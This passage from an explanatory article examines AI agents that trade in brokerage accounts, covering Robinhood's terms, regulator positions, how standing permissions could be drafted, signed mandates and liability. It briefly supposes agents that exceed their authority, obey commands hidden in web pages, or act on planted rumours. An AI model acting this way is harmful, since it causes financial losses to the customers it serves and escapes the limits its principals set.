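Robinhood's terms for connected agents require the customer to "assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". According to Roberts, the company argues that hosting an agent isn't financial advice, and compares an agent's suggestions to those of the internet or a friend. That comparison leaves out the agent's ability to place the order, which a friend doesn't have.

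The client from the rebalancing example could therefore get the same $6,000 sale through Robinhood in two ways. Robinhood Strategies, a registered investment adviser in the same group, could manage the account and would owe the client a fiduciary duty. Or the client could tell a connected agent to keep the account at 60/40, but if the agent sold $60,000 of stocks by mistake, Robinhood's terms would leave the client with the loss. A court might not always accept those terms, and Roberts notes that it is unclear who would be liable.

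### What the regulators have said

Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC in June to clarify this. Their letter, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), contains 13 questions, including whether a brokerage keeps its usual obligations when a customer uses an outside agent, when an agent's developer must register as an adviser, and whether anybody must act in the customer's best interest. The members also point out that an agent may lack information about when a customer will need their money, which is the problem in the house example.

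The members wanted answers by 31 July. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply by 13 August, though there may have been a private one.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerages, first discussed the risks of AI agents in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA published its next annual report on 7 December 2026. Its suggestions to firms include keeping detailed activity logs, establishing clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

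FINRA addressed these suggestions to firms that use agents in their own business, so they don't forbid what Robinhood offers its customers. It is still odd that an amateur investor can, in an afternoon, let an agent place trades when a cautious brokerage would not let its own agent do so. Stricter limits on firms make sense because a firm's agent might reach thousands of accounts, while a customer's can trade in only one, but that difference doesn't help the customer who owns the account.

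Managing someone else's investments at one's own discretion also requires authorisation in the UK and the EU. Regulators there generally treat copy trading, in which an account automatically repeats another investor's trades, as portfolio management if the client doesn't approve each trade. An agent that picks and places trades might be treated the same way, although it is less clear who the manager is when the client supplied the agent.

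The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The European Securities and Markets Authority similarly said in 2024 that investment firms and their management remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. The EU's AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk but does not list portfolio management. In the UK and the EU, as in the United States, the difficult case is an agent that belongs to neither the broker nor an authorised adviser.

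### What a standing permission should contain

The client in the example could give an agent standing authority on terms like these.

| Question | Possible term |
|---|---|
| What may the agent do? | Trade two named funds to return to 60/40 when stocks leave the range of 55% to 65% |
| How much may it trade? | Sell at most $10,000 of stocks a month and realise at most $2,000 of gains a year |
| When does the permission end? | After 12 months, or as soon as the client withdraws it |
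| What suspends it? | Any sign of fraud suspends all trades; a possible need for cash within a year suspends purchases of stocks |
| Who monitors it? | The firm compares the accounts due for review with those the agent reviewed, and a person investigates any gap |
| What goes on record? | The permission, the prices, the version of the rule, the order and the reason for it |
| Who pays for mistakes? | The firm for faulty software and unauthorised trades, the client for market losses on authorised ones |

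The agreed sale of $6,000, with a gain of $1,200, is within both limits in the second row. The $24,000 sale for the house exceeds both, so the agent would have to ask, even if it was confident about the email. The limits also have to apply to totals over a period, because an agent with a limit of $10,000 per trade could still make 30 trades of that size in a day.

A precise permission excludes some trades that the client would have wanted, while the looser permission in Robb's sale allowed an unwanted one. The better compromise is to write precise terms for recurring trades and have the agent propose any others. This keeps questions rare without requiring the client to foresee every situation.

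One reason permissions should expire is that people forget them, as some of Gumbo's users forgot that it was watching. But if a client ignores the renewal notice, nobody rebalances the account. For a 60/40 portfolio this does little harm at first, because stocks usually take months or years to leave a five-point band. A permission to pay the mortgage shouldn't lapse just because the client ignored a notice, since a single missed payment can do harm.

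Changes in the client's circumstances are harder to write into a contract. Retirement, divorce, redundancy, an inheritance or buying a house can all make a 60/40 portfolio unsuitable, and the agent may have only indirect evidence of any of them. It would make sense to let weak evidence reduce the agent's authority but require the client's confirmation to extend it. If the agent pauses trading, it needs to tell the client promptly, because a pause can also do damage. If the agent stopped all trading because of the mortgage email, the client would still have 65% in stocks three months before buying a house.

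With good records, the firm and the client can settle disputes without relying on memory. If the client complains about the $6,000 sale after stocks have risen another 20%, the firm can show the band, the prices that day and the client's signature. An agent's records should also include what the agent had read, such as the lender's email, and its instructions at the time. The model's own explanation is weaker evidence, because it may sound plausible without describing what led to the decision.

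A trade can't be undone once the market has moved. If the agent wrongly sold the extra $18,000 of stocks and they rose 5% before the client noticed, buying them back would cost $900 more than the sale brought in. The client would still owe the $540 of tax, though they would owe less on a later sale because they had paid more for the new shares. In practice, reversing a trade means compensating the client, and it matters who pays.

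The usual argument for making the firm pay is that it can prevent the error. Betterment could test its code, which its clients couldn't see. By the same reasoning, a brokerage should pay if an order exceeded a limit it had promised to enforce, and an agent's developer should pay if the model misread a clear instruction. The client is in the best position to report a house purchase, so a client who was asked and didn't answer should bear at least part of the resulting loss.

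Brokerages can reasonably object to broader liability, because customers who could disown any trade an agent made would keep the profitable ones and demand refunds for the rest. A good record of what the customer authorised would prevent much of this. But it wouldn't settle a dispute over an instruction like "find me opportunities", because almost any trade is consistent with it. With such an instruction, an adviser would at least have to show that the trade suited the client.

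### Permissions that software can check

Some companies are putting limits into a form that a computer can enforce. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. It centres on the mandate, a cryptographically signed statement of what the user has authorised. A payment company can check the signature, and the check would fail if an agent had changed "$120" to "$1,200" after the user signed.

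Users who are present sign the exact basket and price, but those who will be absent can sign a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as two concert tickets for at most $200 before Friday. In the version Google published in 2025, the mandate could name the permitted sellers and products, require that the purchase be refundable, and set an expiry date. The agent then shops on its own, and the seller can check the purchase against the mandate.

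The same method would work for much of the client's permission. A signed mandate could specify the two funds, the monthly limit and the final date, and the brokerage could reject any order that didn't fit. It would reject an oversized order whether the agent had misunderstood the client, forgotten an instruction, or followed a command a stranger had hidden in a web page. The client would also keep a copy, so a firm's poor records would no longer leave the permission in doubt.

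Mandates work less well for conditions that depend on facts outside the transaction. A brokerage can verify that an order is below $10,000, but not that the client has no plans to buy a house. Someone has to tell the brokerage that, and if the agent does, the check is only as reliable as the agent's inference.

A signature also doesn't show that the user understood the terms. Schwab's clients could have signed a mandate for the cash transfers without knowing what Schwab's own analysis showed. And a mandate can't ensure that the agent acts, because it only gives permission. A valid mandate for tax-loss harvesting would have gone unused for nearly three years in the accounts that Betterment's software skipped.

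### How much authority to give

The best argument for giving software broad authority is that people often don't act. If nobody rebalances the original account and stocks double while bonds stay flat, stocks will make up 75% of it. If stocks then fall 40%, the account will lose 30% of its value, compared with 24% for a 60/40 portfolio. The client would have taken on this extra risk without choosing it.

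Betterment's figures give a rough idea of what delay and inaction cost. Clients whose accounts the software scanned every other day lost about $76 on average, while those for whom it did nothing lost about $1,570, or 20 times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the two groups may have had accounts of different sizes and the errors lasted for different periods. But it suggests that waiting a day for approval loses little money if the client replies. Standing authority is worth most to people who wouldn't reply, who are also the least likely to notice a mistake.

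A different risk arises when many clients' accounts trade at once. If a million clients had the same portfolio and the same band as the one in the example, their software would sell about $5.7 billion of stocks as soon as the market had risen 23.8%. Betterment had a small version of this problem and moved to scanning on alternate days because of constraints on its clients' total trading volume.

Rebalancing tends to steady prices because it sells what has risen and buys what has fallen. Agents that respond to news may destabilize them. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will make similar trades and amplify market swings. In the demonstration Roberts saw, Robinhood's customers could choose among only three models, so many agents there will share one. Roberts treats a rush of agents into the same trade as hypothetical, and the risk is plausible but has no documented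 case. Firms could reduce it by spreading scheduled trades over several days, but that wouldn't help if the agents were all reacting to the same headline.

False headlines would be especially dangerous. Almazora reports that criminals use stolen logins to buy small companies' shares through other people's accounts, which pushes up the price. If an agent trades on what it reads on social media, criminals may be able to trigger the same purchases by posting convincing rumours instead of stealing logins.

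The evidence on conflicts of interest is stronger, because Schwab's case actually happened and lasted more than three years. Agents could have similar conflicts. A brokerage that earns money when customers trade benefits if their agents trade often, and a company that charges for an agent's use of a model benefits if the agent does a lot of research. Neither incentive proves that anyone has designed an agent to serve it. *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC's examiners plan to look closely at advisers' fee conflicts over the next year. An agent whose developer isn't registered as an adviser may fall outside those examinations.

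Rebalancing is a good candidate for standing authority because the client can state the rule in a sentence and anybody can check afterwards whether the software followed it. An instruction like "look after my money" contains no rule to check against. People give human advisers instructions almost that vague, but the adviser owes them loyalty and care, and may have to compensate them for failing in those duties. Under Robinhood's terms, if a customer gives a connected agent the same freedom, only the separate account limits the customer's loss.
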